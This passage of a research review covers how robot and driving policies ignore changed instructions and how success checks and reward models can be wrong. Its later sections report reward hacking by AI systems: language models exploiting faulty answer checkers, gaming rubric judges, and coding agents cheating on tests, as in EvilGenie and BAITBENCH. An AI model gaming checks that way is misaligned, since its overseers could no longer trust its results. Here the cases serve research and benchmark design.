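|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
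| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

A robot that chose among the six objects at random would go for the requested one about 17 per cent of the time, so every policy did worse than chance.

The simulated robots had never practised taking the milk from that spot, which could well stop them from finishing the task. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, found that in six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks the target stands in exactly the same place in all 50 standard test episodes. They moved it by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only positions from which a separate model could usually do the task. The success rate of one VLA, X-VLA, fell from 98 to 22 per cent, while that of π0.5 fell only from 98 to 90. But clumsiness can't explain why the robots in the swap test set off towards the old target and, in most cases, put it in the basket.

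The robots may have been heading for a familiar place as much as for a familiar object. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took away the bottle of salad dressing that a robot was supposed to pick up, and the arm still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they put a tin of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. They also replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the arm made almost the same movements as before. These are observations of individual episodes, so they don't show how often these behaviours occur.

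Jiang and colleagues tested four policies on LIBERO-Object by replacing the instructions with random sentences about such things as lamps and whales. The policies still completed the original task in 49 to 87 per cent of episodes, and in 83 to 97 per cent when only the nouns were random. They could evidently infer the task without a meaningful instruction, but an odd sentence often disrupted them.

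### What happens to the new words inside the network

Jiang and colleagues also looked for where the new instruction loses its influence. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the numbers that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 compute for the instruction's words. The probe could identify the requested object almost perfectly, including in the simulated and real scenes where the robots usually picked up something else.

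The probe's success shows that the network does not erase the object's name early on. It is weaker evidence that the network has understood the request, because the probe reads the part of the network that processes the instruction, and the instruction contains the name. The probe did equally well before the models had trained on these robot tasks.

The new words also had some effect on the movements. Jiang and colleagues converted the networks' intermediate results into provisional actions and compared these with the actions for the original instruction. Naming another object in the scene changed the actions more than naming something absent, and a random sentence changed them most. However, the robots' behaviour shows that the changes were usually not towards the requested object.

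Two further measurements suggest where the instruction loses influence. The instruction supplied 26 to 28 per cent of the measured input to π0.5's action generator on LIBERO and about 10 per cent on the real robot, with the rest coming from images and readings of the robot's own position. Training on the robot tasks also changed how π0.5 represents instructions. Before this training, two instructions that named the same object had similar representations in all the layers examined. Afterwards, representations in the middle layers were similar if the instructions came from the same scene. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that either finding causes the failures, and a small share of the input could still be decisive if the network used it well.

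Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, did the reverse experiment, keeping the instruction the same and changing the image. They trained a small VLA on short movements such as "lower the object downward toward the target", where the words alone give the direction. The direction of the predicted movement matched the instruction in 98 of 100 cases with the matching image, in 63 per cent without an image, and in 35 per cent with an image from a movement in the opposite direction. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the policy followed the image more often than the words when the two disagreed.

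### Opposite instructions for self-driving cars

Driving models can have the same problem, because a car that ignores its passenger's instructions may still drive well. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests instructions in pairs. At a junction where turning left and going straight on are both safe, the car is told to turn left in one run and to go straight on in another that starts from the same situation. A car that always turns left succeeds in half the runs but never in both runs of a pair.

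The main test uses 64 pairs of opposite instructions in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each pair comes in three wordings, which makes 192 pairs and 384 runs for each model. A model completes a pair if it succeeds with both instructions. Across six models, 93.2 per cent of the successful runs had no matching success with the opposite instruction. The best models completed 2 of the 192 pairs, or 1.04 per cent. In a second test, set in reconstructions of real roads, a model called Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the route, but completed no pairs.

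In CARLA the models rarely completed any instruction, so these figures don't prove that the cars ignore the words. If a car tries to follow every instruction but succeeds only 8 per cent of the time, and its two results are unrelated, it will complete both instructions about 0.6 per cent of the time. The table shows this comparison for three models in CARLA and for a fourth, DriveMA-2B, which predicted routes for situations from Waymo's road recordings.

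| Model | Single instructions completed | Pairs expected if results were unrelated | Pairs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| SimLingo | 7.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| LMDrive | 12.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| DriveMA-2B | 38.4% | 14.7% | 1.2% |

Poor execution could explain most of the low number of pairs in CARLA. It is much harder to explain the result for DriveMA-2B that way, since that model completed about a twelfth of the expected pairs. The clearest sign in the study that changing the instruction barely changed the plan comes from the Waymo recordings, where You and colleagues compared routes directly. Reference routes for the two instructions in a pair were on average 4.0 metres apart, but the routes that four models predicted were only 0.2 to 0.4 metres apart.

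### Ten tasks in one scene

In November 2026, Ide and colleagues reported the opposite result for robot arms. In each episode of LIBERO-Goal, a benchmark with ten tasks, they replaced the original instruction with the instruction for another task. They then recorded whether the robot completed the newly named task or the original one. They tested eight models for 500 episodes each.

The models completed the named task in 75.8 to 98.8 per cent of episodes and never completed the original one. The table gives the results for four of the eight models and also covers two other changes to the instruction.

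| Model | Original instruction | Named task, after a swap | Original instruction plus two neutral words | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 9.2% |
| π0.5 | 87.4% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 4.8% |
| π0 | 81.2% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 77.6% | 82.8% | 16.0% | 0.0% |

Swapping the instruction lowered π0.5's success rate by one percentage point in this test. In Jiang and colleagues' test on LIBERO-Object, a version of the same model finished the requested task only 11.5 per cent of the time.

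### How the training data reconcile the two results

All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal start with the same table scene, so a policy can't predict the demonstrators' actions from the image alone, and training has to make its actions depend on the instruction. In LIBERO-Object, the image is enough to predict the actions, so a policy that ignored the instruction would do as well as one that used it, and nothing in training favours using the instruction.

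The four policies that Jiang and colleagues tested apparently learned, scene by scene, whether the instruction matters. They had trained on all of LIBERO, including LIBERO-Goal, where they needed the words, yet they ignored the new instruction in the LIBERO-Object scenes. With random sentences as instructions, their success fell to between 4 and 12 per cent on LIBERO-Goal, compared with 49 to 87 per cent on LIBERO-Object.

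The LIBERO-Object swap is also the harder of the two. In LIBERO-Goal, each instruction had already appeared with that scene in training, so the robot only had to select one of ten behaviours it had practised there. A policy could pass this test by treating each sentence as a label for a memorised behaviour. In LIBERO-Object, the scene and instruction had never appeared together in training.

SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, reliably switched tasks when the instruction changed, but its success rate fell from 77.6 to 16.0 per cent when Ide and colleagues added two words that made no difference to the task. A typical altered instruction was "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket instead presumably". A person would find the ending odd but would still know what to do. Two extra words hardly affected six of the eight models, so this weakness isn't general, but it shows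 that a policy can pass an instruction-swap test without a robust understanding of the sentence.

### Familiar words in new arrangements

*RoboFollow* distinguishes understanding an instruction from selecting a practised behaviour. Guo and colleagues built scenes that each allow 4 to 16 tasks, with an average uncertainty of 3.8 bits, and trained nine policies on 50 demonstrations of each of 75 tasks. They tested the policies on trained cases, with objects in swapped positions, with familiar words in new combinations, and with both changes at once. Every test used only movements the robots had practised.

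The *intent score* measures whether the robot tries to do the right thing, such as going for the correct object, even if it then drops the object. The table gives this score for two policies and two kinds of instruction.

| Policy and type of instruction | Trained cases | Objects swapped | Words recombined | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, spatial relations | 99% | 46% | 58% | 45% |
| π0.5, colour, size and shape | 100% | 78% | 32% | 34% |
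| π0, spatial relations | 98% | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| π0, colour, size and shape | 96% | 78% | 36% | 35% |

The near-perfect scores on trained cases agree with Ide and colleagues' result, since the instruction was again the only way to tell which task to do. The words clearly affected what π0.5 did, as its average intent score across all the tests was 56 per cent with instructions and 12 per cent when the instruction was empty.

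Little of this carried over to the other columns. When two objects changed places, an instruction such as "the one on the left" referred to a different object, and π0 scored zero. A policy that chose at random would have scored above zero, so π0 had probably learned to connect the sentence with a particular object or position. The newer π0.5 did better but still chose wrongly about half the time.

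In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 attempts at new ones about the same objects. The new instructions involved a different mix of picking and stacking, so harder movements may explain part of the drop.

### Scenes with more than one task

The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks in every scene. Lian and colleagues call this the fundamental long-term solution, and the LIBERO-Goal results show that it works for tasks a robot has practised. But re-recording existing datasets would be expensive.

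*Counterfactual labels* are a cheaper substitute. They add examples that pair a recorded scene with a different instruction and actions that would carry it out. For instance, if a recording shows a robot driving past a chair on the left, an added example could pair the same view with the instruction to pass on the right and a suitable movement. Glossop and colleagues apply them to navigation in *CAST* (2026) and report that they improve instruction following. The added actions have to be correct, which is easier to ensure for a wheeled robot choosing a direction than for an arm grasping an object that nobody demonstrated grasping.

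More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on 16 tasks involving colour, size and shape, first with 25 demonstrations of each and then with 50. The intent score rose from 88 to 94 per cent on trained cases and from 34 to 38 per cent on recombined words, so the gap barely changed. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the score from 73 to 79 per cent when objects changed places, but left it at 32 per cent on recombined words. They didn't test more varied layouts in training, which might matter most.

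### Training against a vision-only policy

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, tries to get more out of existing data. It compares the policy with an estimate p(a | v) of what a policy would do if it saw only the image, and aims to increase

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ]

Suppose a movement towards the drawer is 90 per cent likely given the image alone and 95 per cent likely given the image and the instruction. The ratio of the second probability to the first is close to 1, and its logarithm is 0.05. If the instruction raises the probability of a movement towards the stove from 10 to 80 per cent, the logarithm is 2.1. The policy therefore gains most from actions that the instruction makes much more likely.

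The system adds 64 artificial tokens to the input and passes only their outputs to the part of the network that generates movements. Each token can use only what comes before it, so tokens placed before the instruction contain only visual information, while tokens placed after it can also use the words. Training uses both orders, but the finished robot always places the tokens after the instruction. The training objective only roughly approximates the ratio. It rewards tokens that help to predict the instruction, but it uses the tokens placed before the instruction, which can't contain anything about the words that the image doesn't already reveal.

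In Lian and colleagues' own tests, the method raised average success from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent on SimplerEnv, a simulator that looked different from the training scenes, and from 47.8 to 52.6 per cent on RoboCasa. The extra tokens alone raised the SimplerEnv figure to 57.5 per cent. A real arm trained to pick up four kinds of vegetable succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts with the method and 71 without it. With a block in a colour absent from training, the arm succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts with the method and 2 without it. Because these tests measured task success, better grasping could account for some of the improvement.

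LangForce, which modifies the model QwenGR00T, didn't help when Guo and colleagues tested it on *RoboFollow*. The table gives intent scores for policies trained on the 16 tasks with colours, sizes and shapes.

| Policy | Trained cases | Objects swapped | Words recombined | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGR00T | 68% | 6% | 31% | 15% |
| QwenGR00T with LangForce | 65% | 6% | 19% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 94% | 76% | 38% | 46% |
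| π0.5 with guidance, scale 1.2 | 56% | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| π0.5 with guidance, scale 1.5 | 44% | 38% | 29% | 25% |

The two sets of results are compatible. LangForce addresses the case where a policy can predict the instruction from the scene, and *RoboFollow*'s scenes already prevent that. The remaining errors occur because policies are poor at identifying what the words refer to, and strengthening the link between words and actions doesn't correct them.

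### Guidance while the robot is running

*Classifier-free guidance* increases the influence of the instruction without changing the training objective. At each step, the policy predicts one action with the instruction, a(ℓ), and another without it, a(∅). The robot then uses

a = a(∅) + w · (a(ℓ) − a(∅))

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary prediction. Setting w = 1.5 makes the instruction's effect on the action 1.5 times as large, in the same direction. If the policy would move the gripper to 0 cm without the instruction and to 4 cm with it, guidance moves the gripper to 6 cm.

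As the table shows, guidance made π0.5 worse on every *RoboFollow* test, including the trained cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because the policy has to guess among many tasks in these scenes when it has no instruction. The difference between its predictions with and without the instruction then depends partly on which task it guessed, and guidance magnifies that noise. Guidance might work better where each scene suggests one task, because the prediction without the instruction is more stable. Some methods are designed for policies that ignore instructions, such as the *counterfactual action guidance* of Fang and colleagues, which *RoboFollow* did not test.

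### Pretraining without images, and better language models

Lin and colleagues kept the policy from relying on images by removing them from the first part of its training. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, described each one in words, and trained the policy to produce the movements from the descriptions and the robot's joint readings. The policy can learn what "lift" or "rotate" means for the arm this way, but not which object is the milk, so it still needs ordinary training with images afterwards.

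Combining this material with ordinary pretraining raised success on real tasks to 83.3 per cent, 45 percentage points higher than with no pretraining. On LIBERO, the best version was 3.4 points better than the same baseline. Lin and colleagues also report that training on movements without images helped more than the same kind of pretraining with images. As with LangForce, these gains are in task success, and an instruction-swap test would measure more directly whether the words have more influence.

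A better vision-language model isn't enough either. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about objects, colours and positions in a *RoboFollow* scene. The model inside the trained π0.5 answered 3 correctly, and a newer model, Qwen3-VL, answered 19. Yet QwenGR00T, which is built on Qwen3-VL, had an intent score of only 6 per cent when objects changed places. Continuing to train it on image questions alongside the robot tasks didn't raise that score. Even when π0.5's own model answered a question correctly, the robot did the wrong thing about half the time.

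### The newest robot models

Guo and colleagues note Physical Intelligence's report that π0.7, the successor to π0.5, follows instructions better because its training data is more diverse and it receives more information with each instruction. This is plausible, since varied data should make it harder to infer the task from the scene. But the outside tests by Jiang, Ide, Guo and their colleagues covered π0.5, not π0.7, so they can't confirm or contradict the company's report.

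Researchers outside Nvidia got less encouraging results with its GR00T N1.7. In Jiang and colleagues' trials on real robots, it went for the requested object 4.2 per cent of the time. They had trained it further on the tasks being tested, as users of such models usually do. Further training on scenes with one task each could undo what a model had learned from more varied data. An instruction-swap test before and after the further training would show whether the fault lies in the original model or in the way people adapt it.

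## Whether success at an instruction can be checked reliably

An instruction-swap test works only if someone can tell which task the robot did. Training with rewards requires the same judgment for thousands of attempts, so a program or a learned model usually does the checking. The agent's real goal is then the region this check accepts, which may differ from the region the instruction describes.

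Let G be the set of states that satisfy the sentence and A the set that the check accepts. A *false positive* is a state in A but not in G, for which the agent gets a reward it hasn't earned. A *false negative* is a state in G but not in A, so the agent does the task and gets nothing. Suppose the instruction is "put the ball in the tray" and the check uses one camera at the front of the table. A ball lying just behind the tray may look as if it is inside, which would be a false positive. If the arm hides a ball that really is in the tray, the check may produce a false negative. (Even a check without either error can accept a result that the speaker didn't want, but that is a fault in the instruction.)

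### An accurate judge with mostly undeserved rewards

Suppose a judge accepts 95 per cent of successes and 2 per cent of failures, and an untrained agent succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts. The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts.

| | Attempts | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 100 | 95 |
| Failures | 9,900 | 198 |

The agent receives 293 rewards, but only 95 of them, about a third, are for successes. The other 198 are for failures that the judge mistook for successes. The judge rarely makes this mistake on any one failure, but there are 99 failures for every success.

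The effect on training depends on which failures the judge accepts. If it accepts 2 per cent of them at random, no way of failing pays more than 2 per cent of the time, while succeeding pays 95 per cent of the time, so the agent still learns to succeed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case for language models and finds that the direction of learning depends on

J = (share of successes accepted) − (share of failures accepted)

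If J is above zero, wrong answers die out and the errors mainly slow learning down. Here J is 0.93.

Now suppose the judge accepts every attempt that leaves the ball just behind the tray and rejects all other failures. It still accepts 198 failures, so J is still 0.93. But leaving the ball behind the tray now earns a reward every time, compared with 95 per cent of the time for the tray itself, and the agent already does it about twice as often. Training will push the agent towards leaving the ball behind the tray.

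The share of deserved rewards rises as the agent improves. If it succeeded half the time, about 98 per cent of its rewards would be deserved. False positives are therefore most dangerous at the start of training on a hard task, when the agent may settle on a wrongly rewarded behaviour before it learns anything better.

### How the checks work

In simulation, a programmer can write the goal predicate by hand. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and describes how LIBERO and similar benchmarks read object positions from the physics engine and test them, which takes very little computation. SimpleVLA-RL used the yes-or-no result of this test as its only reward and reached near-perfect performance from a single demonstration per task. On a real table, though, a robot can only estimate where objects are. Wan and colleagues add that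 one mistake in a predicate affects every result on a benchmark, yet benchmarks seldom report how often their checks are wrong.

A check can instead measure how similar a camera image is to the sentence, using a model trained on captioned pictures, as Cachet and colleagues did to choose a pose. Several systems around 2023 used these similarity scores as rewards. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that adding such rewards could make an agent perform worse. In a set of grid-world tasks, an agent with no extra reward scored 24.9, two agents with similarity rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4, and one with a bonus for exploring scored 55.5.

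Huang and colleagues give two reasons why a model may give a high score to an agent that hasn't followed its instruction. First, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so the model represents them as similar although they require different outcomes. Second, the score doesn't reflect whether the agent completed every step or did the steps in order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn a high score for only picking up the tool. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents got rewards for falling off cliffs.

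A third method is to ask a vision-language model whether the robot has done the task. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) gives the model the instruction, ten frames from the attempt and the last frame from any other cameras. It then converts the model's scores for the words "true" and "false" into a probability of success. Models not trained for this job can be poor judges. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from such a model. The agent's rewards rose during training, but it never completed the task.

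Finally, a language model can write a program that computes the reward. *Eureka* (2023) made this approach well known. Its language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy with each one and reports to the model how the parts of the reward and the success rate changed. If success stays near zero, the system prompts the model to rewrite the whole function. According to Wan and colleagues, the final programs beat human-written rewards on most tasks in a large benchmark.

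However, *Eureka* chooses between its programs using a success measure that someone has already written for the simulator. It automates the reward for partial progress, which Andrychowicz and colleagues had found so hard to design, but not the success check. Without that check, good programs are hard to tell from bad ones. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the first tests of a new program check only that it runs and returns the right type of output, so a program that rewards the robot for pushing the ball away from the tray would pass. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks, which makes each program simpler and presumably makes its mistakes easier to spot.

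### Reward models for real robots

Success on a real robot cannot be read from a physics engine, so recent work has concentrated on training vision-language models to judge robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models, including two of their own, on 2,831 recordings. Each model scored attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Their larger model was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.91.

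Training a judge requires examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successes. Lee and colleagues therefore reversed hindsight relabelling by keeping successful recordings and replacing their instructions with ones the robot had not carried out. For example, they labelled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a failure to clean the pot. They also cut recordings short to show half-finished tasks. Without these two kinds of example, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

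They then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, too, more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

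Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a judge to predict which of two videos shows an instruction carried out better. It also estimates progress in each frame of the first video. Comparisons make failed attempts usable even if nobody has scored them, because an expert demonstration is almost certainly better. With Robometer's rewards, the success rate of a real arm running π0 rose from 20 to 85 per cent on a simple task and from 20 to 70 per cent on a two-stage task. With rewards from the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55 and 20 per cent respectively. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its top score for picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

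These judges are less reliable on unfamiliar robots. Chen measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. RoboJev scored 95.2 per cent on a robot in its training data and 78.2 per cent on recordings from other laboratories. The model it started from did slightly better on those recordings, at 79.4 per cent. If a judge accepted 78 per cent of successes and 22 per cent of failures, only about 3 per cent of the agent's rewards in the earlier example would be for real successes. Some attempts may be impossible to judge from video. A human labeller found the outcome ambiguous in 65 of 200 public recordings. Chen has not yet used RoboJev to train a policy.

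### Opening the wrong drawer

A policy can become more likely both to succeed at a task and to fail at it in a particular way. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often it succeeded and how often it opened the upper drawer instead.

| Source of reward | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
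|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23% | 26% |
| The simulator's own check | 31% | 16% |

Robometer was close to chance at telling successes from failed attempts that opened the upper drawer. Luo and colleagues found that it gave the success a higher score in 54 per cent of these comparisons. The figure was 85 per cent when a random success was compared with a random failure, but most failures in this task achieve very little and are easy to mark down. The success rate alone would also have suggested that Robometer was working.

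They explain the result with a formula for training that keeps the new policy π close to the old one, π₀:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Here τ is an attempt, r(τ) is its reward, and a larger β keeps the policies closer together. Before training, Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successes and 0.61 to attempts that opened the upper drawer. The average over all attempts was 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt got the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts and upper-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while the other failures would fall from 69 to 47 per cent. The actual changes were close to these. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if successes score higher.

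The problem carried over to a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8 per cent of attempts before training, 24 per cent after training in simulation with Robometer, and 10 per cent after training with the simulator's check.

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. The robots in the instruction-swap tests made the same kind of mistake when they went for the wrong object, so Robometer is unlikely to correct it here. Lee and colleagues compared reward models by the success of the resulting policies, and success rose in this experiment too, so these findings are compatible with the correlation they reported.

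### Which error does more harm

Huang and colleagues compared the two errors by adding each to a perfect check. One version failed to reward some correct states. The other rewarded all of them but also gave a small, one-time reward in some wrong places. Agents did worse with the undeserved rewards. Huang and colleagues caution that their tasks were long and offered few rewards, which may exaggerate the difference.

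Most of the later evidence comes from language models that learn to solve problems while a program checks their answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and deliberately added faults to the checking program. Some versions of the program accepted any answer that contained a certain word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, gives the final accuracies.

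| Wrong answers that the program accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Any containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Any containing "python" | 0.6% |

If answers that begin with "Certainly" always pass the check, a model can use that opening and still do the sum properly, but training no longer rewards it for getting better at sums. The word "python" did more harm because it led the model to write code it couldn't run and make up the output, so the model lost the ability it had. Accuracy could collapse even if very few wrong answers passed at first, so the initial error rate could not be used to predict the collapse.

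Another version accepted answers that were nearly right. Within about 50 training steps almost every answer passed, and the model stopped improving before it could do the sums exactly. Accepting nearly right answers was like adding a tolerance around a goal state, and the model learned to reach the larger region.

False negatives mostly delayed learning. When the program rejected correct answers in a common format, the model switched to another format and caught up. When it rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. A false negative shrinks the accepted region, but the agent can usually still reach some of what remains.

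Random errors in checking answers lowered accuracy only slightly in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026). With a standard training method, rejecting 10 per cent of correct answers lowered average accuracy from 48.4 to 47.8 per cent, and accepting 10 per cent of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8.

Not all studies find that false positives are worse than false negatives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its results don't establish this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), models learned to program with weak tests that let some faulty code through. Nearly half of the extra reward went to code with real bugs, yet the share of faulty code that passed did not grow. False negatives can also do serious harm when the reward comes from a network trained to tell demonstrations from the agent's own attempts. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020)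 found that they significantly held back agents learning to follow instructions this way, presumably because the network learns to reject the agent's attempts even when they succeed.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by asking whether the agent can find an error and repeat it. A false positive the agent can trigger at will is far more dangerous than a frequent but random one. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so some of it may not apply to robots. The drawer experiment does fit their explanation, because a robot can easily repeat the action of opening the upper drawer.

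### Thresholds, panels and whole attempts

The simplest remedy is to require more confidence before giving a reward. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked for a plain yes or no answered "yes" too often, so it counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. Suppose a stricter threshold cut the share of failures accepted in the earlier example from 2 to 0.2 per cent, but also cut the share of successes accepted from 95 to 80 per cent. In 10,000 attempts, the agent would then get 80 rewards for successes and about 20 for failures.

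Huang and colleagues also gave each reward only once, and reduced it for instructions that the model marked as fulfilled suspiciously often. This raised one agent's score in the grid world from 12.4 to 37.5, but lowered it by 15 per cent in Crafter, a survival game. A threshold works only if successes score higher than the failures it is meant to exclude. It would help little with the upper drawer, where the average scores were 0.64 and 0.61.

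Another option is a panel of judges that must all agree. If three judges each accepted 2 per cent of failures independently, all three would accept fewer than 1 in 100,000 failures. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. Robometer and RoboReward both rewarded the robot for opening the wrong drawer, so a panel of the two would probably have done the same.

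Checking the whole attempt helps. On unfamiliar robots, RoboJev ranked a success above a failure 89 per cent of the time when given frames from the whole attempt, and 78 per cent of the time when given only the last frame. But Robometer also receives frames from the whole attempt, and it still had the drawer problem.

Luo and colleagues solved that problem by changing the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, their program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, redraws the images and has Robometer score them again. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show an attempt that achieved nothing. With this reward, the arm opened the middle drawer 31 per cent of the time and made the upper-drawer mistake 16 per cent of the time, which was as good as with the simulator's own check. Withholding the reward whenever another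 object moved didn't work, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The method needs a simulator for training and an instruction that names the objects to be moved, which "Tidy the table" doesn't do.

They also propose a test to run before training. The untrained robot makes a few hundred attempts, a person or a program labels them, and the researchers check whether any wrong-object failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. The test was right in all nine of their experiments, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one, the robot had to stack a red cube that sat next to a similar decoy, and the test indicated that the robot would learn to stack the decoy. During training, this mistake rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts.

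### Tests and rubrics for language-model agents

Language-model agents that write code or answer questions also learn from success checks. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that run the program on sample inputs. The instruction is to write a correct program, but the accepted region contains every program that passes the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. For 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled in the study, an automated search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

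Rules that compare a mathematical answer with a reference solution mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit, 38.5 per cent of the answers they had rejected were correct, often written in a different notation. Language models used as judges tend to accept wrong answers. Some have approved an answer that consisted of a single colon. When one group trained a model with such a judge, 94 per cent of the model's answers ended up as the words "Thought Process:".

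For essays or medical advice, the check is often a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a trained model whose answers scored higher on the rubric for 85.8 per cent of questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should include, so the trained model included more of them. Its answers became more complete but also longer and less accurate. It could earn some of the marks for safety by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

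*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. An agent exploits the judge if training increases the bias. True quality is hard to observe, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers every 20 training steps. A widening gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the agent is learning to exploit the judge used for training, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. To counter this exploitation, the paper randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

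Several benchmarks now measure how often agents pass a check without doing what the user asked. *SpecBench* (2026) compares an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on hidden tests of the same program. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a trap in each of 89 coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes a forbidden shortcut. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combines hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files. Two of the three commercial coding agents it tested, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated explicitly. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

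In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading agents worked on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem. The agents exploited them in 57.1 per cent of runs, often after recognising that the result was invalid. Because the shortcuts were deliberate, this figure doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Fixing the check may work better. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers closed loopholes in the programs that graded a set of agent tasks. Cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

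## What an instruction leaves unsaid

Suppose a user types "put the red ball left of the blue block" when a coffee cup is in the ball's way. The arm sweeps the ball across the table and knocks the cup onto the floor. The ball is now left of the block, so the result passes even a perfect success check, though the user wouldn't accept it. The instruction doesn't mention the cup or how the arm should move.

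### The cheapest acceptable result

An agent trained to reach its goal quickly may move or break anything not mentioned in the goal if that saves a step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room as fast as possible when there is a vase on the shortest path.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built 32 simulated household tasks in which a damaging shortcut still reaches the goal. Most simulators don't model damage, so a robot that slams a plate down scores as well as one that sets it down gently. In *OopsieVerse*, every object has a health value that starts at 100 and falls when the object suffers impacts, squeezing, extreme temperatures or spilled liquid. The mechanical damage in each time step is

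damage = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)

Fragile objects have a low threshold and a high Λ. A designer can subtract the lost health from the reward, or end the attempt when something breaks. The video judge in *RoboGrade* (2026) reports whether the robot finished the task and, as separate items, whether it knocked anything over, broke anything or hit a person.

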